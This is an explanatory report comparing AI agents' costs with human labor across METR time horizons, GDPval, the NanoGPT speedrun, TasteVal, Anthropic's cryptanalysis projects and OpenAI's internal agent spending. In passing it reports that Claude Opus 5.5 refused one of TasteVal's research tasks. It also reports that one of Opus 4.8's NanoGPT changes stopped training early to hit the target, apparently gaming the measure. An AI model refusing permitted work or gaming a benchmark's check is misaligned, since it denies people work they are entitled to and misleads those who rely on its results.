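Each budget in the last column is the hourly cost multiplied by the task length. GPT-5 needed about 25 times the budget to extend its time horizon from 45 minutes to two hours. Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point.

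That comparison between models depends on provisional prices. METR had priced o3 and GPT-5 as if they were o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked surprisingly costly, thought they might be several times cheaper, and warned against relying on the finding that they cost as much as human labor. A similar METR chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. This suggests that the models looked expensive partly because METR used o1's price.

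As with o3-preview, a wrong price distorts comparisons between models but largely cancels out when comparing runs of the same model. GPT-5's hourly cost rises from $13 to $120, and that ninefold increase would remain at any price. Ord's evidence that a single model's last gains are expensive is therefore much stronger than the evidence that newer models cost more per hour than older ones.

Like other score curves taken from one long run, the chart probably understates what small budgets can achieve, because METR tells agents their token limit. Some models did not submit an answer until the last moment, so their curves jump suddenly at the end. They may have been making progress while their curves looked flat.

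### The cost of successful runs

The Redwood reply uses the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI run divided by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, its author took the median ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of the model's time horizon. The median was about 3% for current frontier models, or $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. The ratio did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and among successful runs it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

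A second calculation tests whether progress depends on expensive runs. The reply caps spending at some fraction of the human cost and fits two curves against task length, one for the chance that the model completes a task and one for the chance that a successful run stays under the cap. Their product is the chance that the model completes the task under the cap, and the "affordable time horizon" is the longest task length for which that chance is at least 50%.

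This affordable time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under caps from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, about as fast as with no cap. At a human rate of $120 an hour, the 1/32 cap is $3.75 per hour of human work. The tighter caps shortened Claude Opus 4's time horizon only modestly. Some models did not qualify under the strictest caps, so those trends have fewer data points, but enough recent models remained to make a large slowdown unlikely.

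### The two figures for GPT-5

The reply's main objection is that Ord divides the cost of one set of tasks by the length of another. A larger budget can raise a model's time horizon by letting it finish tasks much longer than that horizon. The budget must be large enough for those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter time horizon.

Suppose an agent spends $1 per hour of human work on every task it solves, and it solves enough four-hour tasks to raise its time horizon to 1.6 hours. It needs a budget of $4 per task to solve the four-hour tasks. Dividing that budget by the time horizon gives $2.50 an hour, even though each successful run cost only $1 an hour.

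GPT-5 roughly fits this pattern in the reply's data. Its successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of at least $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. According to the reply, the high figure comes from dividing the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour time horizon.

| Method for GPT-5 | Cost | Human time | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's method, o1's prices | about $240 | 2 hours | $120 |
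| Ord's method, the reply's prices and newer METR data | at least $10 | 1.6 hours | at least $6 |
| Median successful run | $1.29 | about 1.5 hours | about $0.90 |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of about 140. Different prices and newer data account for a factor of up to 20, and the choice of method accounts for the remaining factor of about 7. Task length explains a factor of 2.5 (4 divided by 1.6) within that 7, and the rest comes mostly from comparing a budget that covers unusually expensive runs with the cost of a typical run.

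For the models it covers, the reply estimates that Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour at the new prices. These figures are 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs. But even the highest is less than half of Ord's human rate, so at the new prices neither method supports the finding that frontier models cost as much as engineers. The estimates only approximate Ord's method, because the reply measures the budget needed to reach 95% of a model's full time horizon rather than Ord's saturation point.

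The objection is partly right, because a spending cap is the most a run could cost and most runs cost less. But the median cost of a successful run is not what customers pay either, because they also pay for failed runs and the occasional very expensive success.

### Failed runs

A model fails about half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, so each solved task costs, on average, one successful run plus one failed run. If each run costs 3% of human pay, a solved task costs 6% of human pay. If a successful run costs 3% and a failed run costs 30%, a solved task costs 33%. AI would lose its cost advantage only if the average failed run cost nearly as much as paying a person to do the task.

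The reply also includes a version of its main chart that includes failed runs. The median ratio rises for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, and changes little for most other models. The chart still shows no upward trend. But a median over all runs doesn't measure the cost per solved task, and it can stay low even when a few runs are very expensive, as on FrontierPhysics.

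Capping the cost of each attempt gives a firmer limit. If every attempt stops at 1/32 of human cost and half succeed, each solved task costs an average of at most 1/16 of human cost, or about 6%, including failed attempts. To set the cap, a user would need to estimate in advance how long a person would take.

According to the reply, companies could also retry the failures they identify. But METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retries would help only with that last group.

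### Estimated token costs

The reply's dollar figures are estimates, because METR's public data usually give only a total token count for each run. The reply's author multiplied that total by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This assumes half the tokens are input and half are output.

The resulting estimate can be far too high for long agent runs, because cached input makes up a large share of their tokens. The earlier example run, which cost $29, would be estimated at $306 using the average of Opus 5's input and output prices. The error was probably much smaller for METR's older runs, since the estimates were reasonably close for a few tasks where METR had recorded the exact cost.

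The method could also underestimate the cost of a run that consisted mostly of output. At Anthropic's prices, where output costs five times as much as input, an all-output run would cost 1.7 times the estimate, which would raise 3% to 5%. Overestimates can be much larger, so the assumed split is more likely to overstate the cost ratio than to understate it.

OpenRouter's prices can also differ from a developer's own. According to the reply, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice as much on OpenRouter as it did from Anthropic. The reply also uses the prices of successor models for o1-preview and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Errors of this size could raise or lower the cost ratios of individual models, but even a threefold error would leave the typical ratio below 10%.

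The trend in the ratio is less certain than its low level. METR used different harnesses for different models, and changing the harness can change the cost of a run. Few tasks are near any given time horizon, too. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the reply's selection would contain about five of them. The newer suite is larger, but a handful of unusually cheap or expensive tasks could still affect the ratio for one model.

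### Which people the comparison uses

Both analyses depend on METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. If people needed half as long, Ord's hourly costs and the reply's cost ratios would both double. The trend would not change if the times were off by the same factor for every task, but the error may grow with task length. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in their times for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

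METR excludes failed human attempts, just as the reply's main figure excludes failed AI runs. Including the failed human attempts would raise the human cost, but might overstate it because some contractors lacked the right expertise. METR also paid bonuses for success, which gave contractors a reason to abandon hard tasks for others.

Experience with the particular project makes a larger difference. METR's contractors are skilled, but they start without knowing the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from one of METR's own projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. An AI run that costs 3% of a contractor's pay for a task would cost 15% to 54% of a maintainer's.

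One of those problems took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5 minutes. At $120 an hour, that is $162 and $10. An AI run at 3% of the contractor's cost would be about $5. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review each solution, which adds another $7. The $12 total is about 7% of the contractor's cost, but about $2 more than the maintainer would cost. The example is extreme and rests on very little data, but it shows that whether a run saves money can depend on whom it replaces.

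METR's tasks avoid most of this problem because they need little background knowledge and a program can usually mark the answers. The 3% figure therefore applies best to self-contained work that a company might otherwise give to a freelancer or new employee.

### Larger tasks and more spending per unit of work

An earlier post on the same blog, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons a run might cost more. The model may be doing a larger task, which would also take a person longer, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second reason makes AI less competitive with people.

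Suppose an older model completes a half-hour task for $1.80, and a newer model completes a four-hour task for $14.40. The second run costs eight times as much, but each costs 3% of what an engineer paid $120 an hour would earn for the same task. If the newer model needed $144, its run would cost 30% of the engineer's pay. Another tenfold increase in that percentage would make the AI three times as expensive as the engineer, so progress that kept raising it this way could not continue for long without cheaper computing.

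Redwood Research expects each model's cost to grow roughly in line with task length up to some point, beyond which further gains become much more expensive. With a better model, that point comes at a longer task length. The post illustrates this with made-up data, so it offers a way to interpret the measurements but no evidence about how costs have changed. It also allows for exceptions and suggests that AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did depend on much more computing relative to human cost.

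A model can be cheap on most tasks and still need a very large budget for its last gains. Ord's figures near the saturation point mostly describe this expensive range, so they are useful to someone who wants a particular model's best result and needs to know what the last improvement will cost. The reply's figures describe typical successes near each model's time horizon, so they are more relevant to whether newer models can do longer work at a similar share of human pay.

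The reply's results also support part of Ord's argument. If the cost ratio stays at 3% and the time horizon doubles every three months, the cost of a run at the time horizon also doubles every three months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow from one hour to 16 hours, and the cost of a run at that horizon would grow from $3.60 to about $58. The cost per task would grow exponentially, as Ord proposed, but the cost per hour of human-equivalent work would stay the same.

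Ord later took a more cautious view in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of Ord's essays, writing that METR's limited data had given only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". A participant pointed out that paying more per hour could be worthwhile if a task's value rises faster than its length. Valuing tasks at a constant hourly wage excludes this possibility, because it assumes that a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much.

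Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that Ord missed how quickly the price of a given capability falls by including only models that were the best available at release. This weakens the case for a lasting cost problem, but it does not show that the newest model is affordable at launch.

Ord had asked METR to plot hourly cost against release date for a wider range of models. METR's July 2026 note on capability measures defines a cost comparison between agents and people at a fixed score, and an "expenditure horizon" that compares them at equal budgets. It does not calculate the trend Ord asked for, and METR's current tasks may no longer be long enough to measure it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Applying the 3% figure to tasks that take a person several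 days would therefore mean extrapolating beyond the range METR can measure well, and into the range where Rein expected costs to rise.

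## Agents and experts compared on money spent for the same result

The cost ratios from METR's run records compare an agent's cost with an assumed wage for work that people had done separately. A few studies make a more direct comparison by having people and agents work on the same problems and calculating the cost of both. Their results differ widely. In one, an agent matched the best of several experts for about 3% of what a single expert cost. In another, two of six agents found no real improvement with budgets of up to $10,000.

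### What a person's work costs

The hourly wage assumed for human experts varies almost threefold between studies. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses the median wage for each occupation, which averages about $54. *TasteVal*, a test of research judgement (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), uses $119 for AI researchers. METR (2026) uses $150 in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These are all rates for skilled work, unlike the fees that ARC Prize paid members of the public.

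METR chose $150 an hour to match a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. The rate is that salary divided by 2,000 hours, so it excludes payroll taxes, benefits and office space, which would raise the human cost in the comparison. Pay also affects who takes part in a study. METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour in one study of AI assistance after paying $150 in an earlier one, and thinks the lower rate probably helped to skew the sample.

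Hours are harder to establish than wages. Jaffe and Sherburn hired experts, but volunteers had already done the work on NanoGPT, so METR had to reconstruct how long it took. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. Multiplying the model's estimates by 1.58, to match the contributors' total for the six records, raised this to about 16 hours per 1%.

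The interviews and the model's estimates agree only because METR adjusted one to fit the other, though The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* presents them as two approaches that reached the same figure. The 95% interval for the adjustment is 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone allows anything from 11 to 26 hours for a 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, the speedup would cost between $1,600 and $3,900, compared with the $2,500 METR uses.

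Much of this time went into ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours exploring, mostly without result. For another, a contributor spent three days trying some 30 ideas, and one worked. METR's estimate includes those hours but leaves out people who tried and never set a record, as well as general thinking and discussion. For one contributor, METR puts that thinking and discussion at "several days" a year in its main text but at about 500 hours in its interview notes. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work, so counting them could double the human cost.

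Experience with the problem can matter even more. The same contributor needed about 70 hours for a first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes for the last one, which the contributor called unrepresentative. Jaffe and Sherburn chose people with research experience close to the task and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before timing began, but these experts were still new to the task itself.

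### Review and rework

Someone usually has to check a model's work and redo whatever fails. Let M be the cost of the model's run, R the cost of the review, H the cost of having an expert do the task, and w the share of results that pass. The expected cost of trying the model first is

M + R + (1 − w)H

In an invented example, a model run costs $1, a review of its result costs $80, and an expert charges $400 for the same task. If half of the results pass review and the expert redoes the rest, the expected cost is $1 + $80 + 0.5 × $400 = $281. The run costs 1/400 as much as the expert, but the total is still about 70% of the expert's price, and a free model would lower it by only $1.

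Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation from measured times. Their experts took 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes, worth $86. About 39% of GPT-5's results were good enough.

| GPT-5 on GDPval | Cost saving | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's run alone | 474-fold | 90-fold |
| One try, then review and rework | 1.18-fold | 1.12-fold |
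| Repeated tries until a result passes | 1.63-fold | 1.39-fold |

The last row is too optimistic when tasks vary in difficulty, as is a cost-of-pass calculated from averages. GPT-4o, an older model, passed only 12.5% of the time, and trying it once before turning to the expert cost more than using the expert from the start.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models should pass more often. But even if a model always succeeded, $86 of checking would limit the saving to about fourfold. Larger savings require cheaper review, such as grading by a program.

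The cost of review and rework can also justify a high inference budget. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the success rate saves an average of $4 of expert labor per task. If raising the model's bill from $1 to $50 per run brought the success rate to 70%, the expected cost would fall from $281 to $250.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad result and that fixing one costs as much as starting again. Missed errors would reduce the saving, and drafts that need only small corrections would increase it.

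### How to find the crossing point

GDPval compares finished work, but in open-ended research people and agents can both keep improving a result, so the comparison depends on when they stop. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave both the same seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agents. Those agents are two years old, but the pattern led METR to look for the budget at which experts overtake agents. RE-Bench also plotted scores against spending, but left out the cost of computing for experiments.

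With s_A(x) for the agent's score curve and s_H(x) for people's, METR defines the expenditure horizon as

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

"Sup" stands for supremum, which here is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people. The next table uses METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1% for people and invented results for an agent.

| Money spent | Agent's speedup | People's speedup | What people would cost for the agent's speedup | Saving from using the agent |
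|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.60% | 0.20% | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.90% | 0.40% | $2,250 | $1,250 |
| $2,000 | 1.10% | 0.80% | $2,750 | $750 |
| $3,000 | 1.20% | 1.20% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 | 1.25% | 1.60% | $3,125 | −$875 |

The curves cross at $3,000, the agent's expenditure horizon, but the most the agent saves a buyer in the table is $1,250, after $1,000 of spending. The next $1,000 would add 0.2 points if spent on the agent or 0.4 points if spent on people, so a sensible buyer would switch to people at that point.

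Running the agent a second time would not double the buyer's gain. According to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run starts with the easy ones already gone. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the agent and human curves will no longer cross, so the horizon will have no finite value.

### The NanoGPT runs

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors race to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They have set 82 records since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates the human effort at 1,650 hours, or about $250,000.

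METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, and allowed each up to $10,000 and five days. The agents had constant use of 32 H100s, and their experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Tokens would therefore account for $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 bill. The human estimate leaves out computing, but this makes little difference. The two contributors METR interviewed spent roughly $170 to $500 per record on computing, compared with about $3,600 worth of labor.

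Some of the agents' apparent gains came from chance. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest tends to keep a lucky one. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If chance variation were, for illustration, 0.3%, the fastest of 650 versions with no real improvement would look about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. All of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

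Reruns were affordable because each took less than two minutes. METR points out that verifying a change to how a frontier model is trained may cost millions of dollars in computing.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
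|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. METR argues that the speedup at the crossing point should be more stable than the dollar figure. That holds for Opus 4.8 between the lower two rows, where the speedup is 1.32% and 1.44%, but not in the top row, where it is only 0.12%. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 budget, so it appears to rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money.

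Cheaper tokens would hardly have changed the horizon in the middle row. People would charge $3,600 for a speedup of 1.44%, so even if the agent had reached it for free, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,600. METR also expects a more efficient harness to save money without changing the horizon much. In these runs, the horizon mainly measures how much improvement an agent can find and is a poor guide to what the agent costs.

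The horizons also include improvements that the project might reject. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best models' changes. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 per 1%, the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup is worth about $2,250. One of Opus 4.8's rejected changes stopped training as soon as the model being trained reached the target. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data. The agents' costs do not include the maintainer's time.

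Newer models have overtaken all six. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest about the optimizer, the part of the training code that adjusts the model's weights. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5's run lasted longer, at almost nine days, but it had already closed 41% of the gap after 24 hours, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8. A single run by any of these models would usually achieve less.

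Prime Intellect, which sells computing, gives token counts instead of dollars. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap with 183 million tokens. At list prices, those tokens would cost about $110 if all the input was cached and $930 if none was, excluding the cost of processors. We can't calculate an expenditure horizon from these results without a human cost for the same contest, but they suggest that METR's $3,300 estimate of what the best agents can do is out of date.

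### Efficiency with experimental computing

Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as human experts in its use of computing for experiments, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The figure covers only that computing, so it is not a comparison of total cost.

TasteVal has eight new AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2.

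The measured time includes only the time when the processor is busy. Within an overall limit of 120 hours, a model can generate any number of tokens while choosing what to try next without adding to the measured time. Spending more on inference can therefore improve the multiplier while making the work more expensive.

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it used the processor 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost of a run rose by 53%. At their price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours of processor time cost $100, so the gain in efficiency saves at most about $28. The extra thinking cost roughly $140, judging by the average cost of Opus 5.5's runs, so it would pay for itself only if each experiment needed at least five such processors. The gain in efficiency is also uncertain, since its interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

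The paper also gives total costs, which differ by far more than the multiplier. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including tokens and processor time for all the agents. An average run by an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary. The Opus 5.5 run therefore cost about 3% as much as the expert's, the same ratio that Redwood Research estimated for METR's software tasks using very different methods.

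The 3% figure may overstate the agent's cost. The standard is the best of about three experts per task, and a buyer who could not tell in advance which would do best would have to pay all three, about $27,000 in total. The set-up was also inefficient. When Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote the code itself, it performed about as well, but its token bill fell from $190 to $101.

Other features of the test favour the agent. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data, whereas a customer would have had to find someone else to do it. The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts in that comparison had also still seen their scores.

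### Why the cost ratios differ

The three studies give cost ratios from less than 1% to almost 300%.

| Comparison | AI cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, GPT-5, run only | $0.76 | $361 | 0.2% |
| GDPval, GPT-5, with review and rework | $307 | $361 | 85% |
| NanoGPT, Claude Opus 4.8, whole run | up to $10,000 | about $3,600 | up to 280% |
| TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 | $282 | $9,123 | 3% |

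Opus 4.8 took part in both NanoGPT and TasteVal, so newer models alone don't explain the contrast between them. On TasteVal, its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, at no more than about $290 per run. On NanoGPT, it spent its whole budget on a speedup that people could have delivered for about a third of the money.

One likely reason is that contributors had spent two years improving the NanoGPT code, while TasteVal's problems were new and still had easy gains left. But under METR's account of how agents find improvements, earlier human work should not change how agents compare with people. Only earlier work by agents should, and the NanoGPT code did contain some. NanoGPT's contributors also had months of practice on that one program, while TasteVal's experts had a few hours of reading. Spending by the agents was also very different, because they had 32 processors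 to keep busy in METR's test and one in TasteVal.

The studies agree that agents are good value for a first, modest result. On TasteVal, $282 would have paid for less than two and a half hours of an expert's time. In METR's data, the agents with positive horizons also beat people at small budgets. Nobody has yet shown how well an agent does on TasteVal with the full $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn think it could do considerably better, but the NanoGPT curves flattened early, which is a reason for doubt.

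### People working with AI

In practice, researchers use agents as tools, but these comparisons mostly set agents against people. Even TasteVal's experts had an AI write all their code, so their $9,123 is the cost of a person working with a coding agent. The rules only barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments.

METR expects a person who uses AI well to achieve more per dollar than the person or the AI could alone, but it cites earlier research in which people did worse with AI than without it. The combination is hard to measure. METR thinks its developer study probably missed the most active AI users, and some participants said they chose different tasks when they had an agent to help.

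METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided that problem by giving all participants the same task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would be the cheaper choice even if its tokens and experiments cost several hundred dollars more.

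## Costs reported for single projects and by organisations in daily use

Some of the largest bills for AI work come from outside benchmarks. Anthropic has reported spending about $100,000 on a single research problem, and one software developer's agents cost more than $1 million in a month. By comparison, METR allowed its agents up to $10,000 per run on the NanoGPT speedrun. The larger sums paid for work that somebody wanted done, and no benchmark covers such budgets. These costs are also the hardest to compare, because the people who spent the money usually chose the problem themselves. They did not repeat the work with another model or a smaller budget, and their totals may leave out failures.

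### Two cryptographic attacks at $100,000 each

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

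Anthropic describes the $100,000 as "API cost", presumably meaning what a customer would pay for the same tokens rather than what the computing cost Anthropic. It comes to about $1,700 an hour, over 90 times the hourly cost of the MirrorCode run that rebuilt gotree, partly because several agents worked on HAWK at the same time.

The bill covers finding, developing and verifying the attack, including dead ends within the project. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. It excludes the time of the Anthropic researcher who worked with the model for a week, mostly giving advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a full 40-hour week would add only $6,000.

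Human time mattered much more in a second project at about the same price. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and produced a billion output tokens in the process. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish, but the AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that learning the field, checking the result and writing the paper took several hundred hours. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the cost. Specialists in cryptography would probably have needed less time.

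It is unclear whether the AES bill includes the earliest runs, in which the model abandoned the problem as too hard. A researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, suggested the harder version of the problem that it eventually solved, and kept it from switching to another cipher. These messages took almost no time to write, but the model might not have found the attack without them. Counting the hours people worked can therefore understate how much a project depended on them.

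Neither project provides a cost ratio, because nobody measured what the same result would have cost with human experts. At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 667 hours of an expert's time, or about four months. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but it is not known how many hours reviewers spent looking for this kind of attack.

### Missing failures

Case reports usually describe successes. If a company attempts 51 different problems at $1,000 each and solves only the last, a report on the successful attempt could correctly give its cost as $1,000, but the company spent $51,000 to get that one success. If each failure cost 1.27 times as much as the success, the ratio in the software-analysis study described earlier, the total would be $64,500.

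Even the full $51,000 is a poor estimate of what the next success will cost. If every attempt has the same chance of success, one success after 50 failures gives a 95% confidence interval of $14,000 to $2 million for the average cost per success.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes with the Erdős conjectures each cost less than $300, but the cost per success was roughly $10,000 with failures included. A case report on either success would likewise have given only the lower figure.

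In OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release, the cost per result was about 11 times the average cost per problem, because most of the problems tried produced no result. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given it about 4,000. If OpenAI had spent an average of $100 per problem, for example, the total would have been $400,000, or about $1,075 per result. The cost per complete solution would have been higher, because the 372 include partial progress.

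Anthropic also reports cryptography costs selectively. It gives them for its two strongest attacks, on HAWK and AES, but not for its weaker results on five other cryptographic algorithms. Most or all of the weaker results came after the HAWK and AES projects, so their cost should not be counted in those projects' totals. But anyone deciding whether to spend another $100,000 on cryptanalysis would need to know what the later searches cost, along with any that found nothing. If Anthropic had spent $100,000 on each of the seven algorithms, the cost per strong attack would have been $350,000.

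The choice of problem can also make the cost unrepresentative. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry, so the model had a promising place to look. A scheme without such a lead might cost much more to attack, or might have no weakness.

### A month of agent-run coding

A much larger bill comes from software development. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports on Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. His bill of $1.3 million a month is about $43,000 a day. It would pay 52 people at METR's assumed salary of $300,000 a year.

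The total does not show whether the agents did as much work as 52 people. Calculating the cost per task would require knowing how many changes the agents completed and what share of them Steinberger kept. A full comparison with human developers would also include the time people spent directing the agents and checking their work.

The bill is also a poor guide to what other developers would pay. Steinberger has joined OpenAI, whose models the agents used, and may have less reason to economise than an outside customer. OpenAI also lets OpenClaw users run agents through a $23-a-month subscription. Anthropic blocked its subscribers from doing so because it considered such heavy use unsustainable at a flat rate. Two people whose agents use the same number of tokens could therefore pay very different amounts.

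### OpenAI's spending per researcher

Case reports cover selected projects, but OpenAI has also published figures for its whole research organisation. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses the prices customers pay to value the tokens that its researchers' coding agents use. OpenAI published a follow-up in November with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The table also uses figures from Willison's *Research acceleration* (2026), a blog post describing OpenAI's September chart, and from two news articles, 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) and Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

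| Period in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Heaviest users, per day |
|---|---|---|
| February | almost nothing | |
| June | about $150 | |
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| November report | $2,400 | up to $23,000 |

The August figure for the heaviest users is the 90th percentile, so one researcher in ten used at least that much.

In the Epoch AI analysis *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines to the value of the researchers' usage. The median rose from $600 to $2,400, which is two doublings. If the later figure describes October, usage kept growing at about the rate Emberson found. With growth this fast, a daily figure needs a date, because one from August understates autumn spending by a factor of four.

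At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs $1,200. The median researcher's agents therefore cost twice that at list prices, and the heaviest users' agents up to 19 times as much. Mink notes in the newsletter The Rundown AI that these figures use public prices, not what OpenAI pays to run its own models. They therefore do not show that OpenAI spends more on agents than on staff.

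The median also doesn't show how unevenly researchers use agents. In August, the top tenth each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next four tenths at least $600. The average was therefore at least $940, over 50% above the reported median. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the median researcher may not spend the day running experiments.

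### From daily spending to cost per task

Converting daily spending into a cost per finished task requires a count of the tasks finished each day, which can't be worked out from OpenAI's published success rates alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Suppose the median researcher's $2,400 a day all goes on tasks of two to four hours. If the agents attempted 10 a day, they would finish 4.6 at $522 each. If they attempted 40, they would finish 18.4 at $130 each.

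At $150 an hour, a three-hour task is worth $450 of a person's time, so spending $2,400 a day on AI at list prices breaks even if the agents finish about 5.3 such tasks a day. At a 46% success rate, a researcher would need to give them about 12. At $23,000 a day, the agents would need to finish 51 tasks, which means attempting about 111. These estimates are rough because they ignore the time researchers spend on supervision and the tasks agents finish with human help.

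The OpenAI report from November also compares agent usage with human labor costs. Such a comparison shows the size of the agents' bill relative to staff costs, but it would not show the cost per task without a count of finished tasks.

Agents' running time can't replace a count of tasks either, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. In mid-August, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labor. Dividing the average spending of at least $940 by those hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour, a useful rough price for keeping an agent running.

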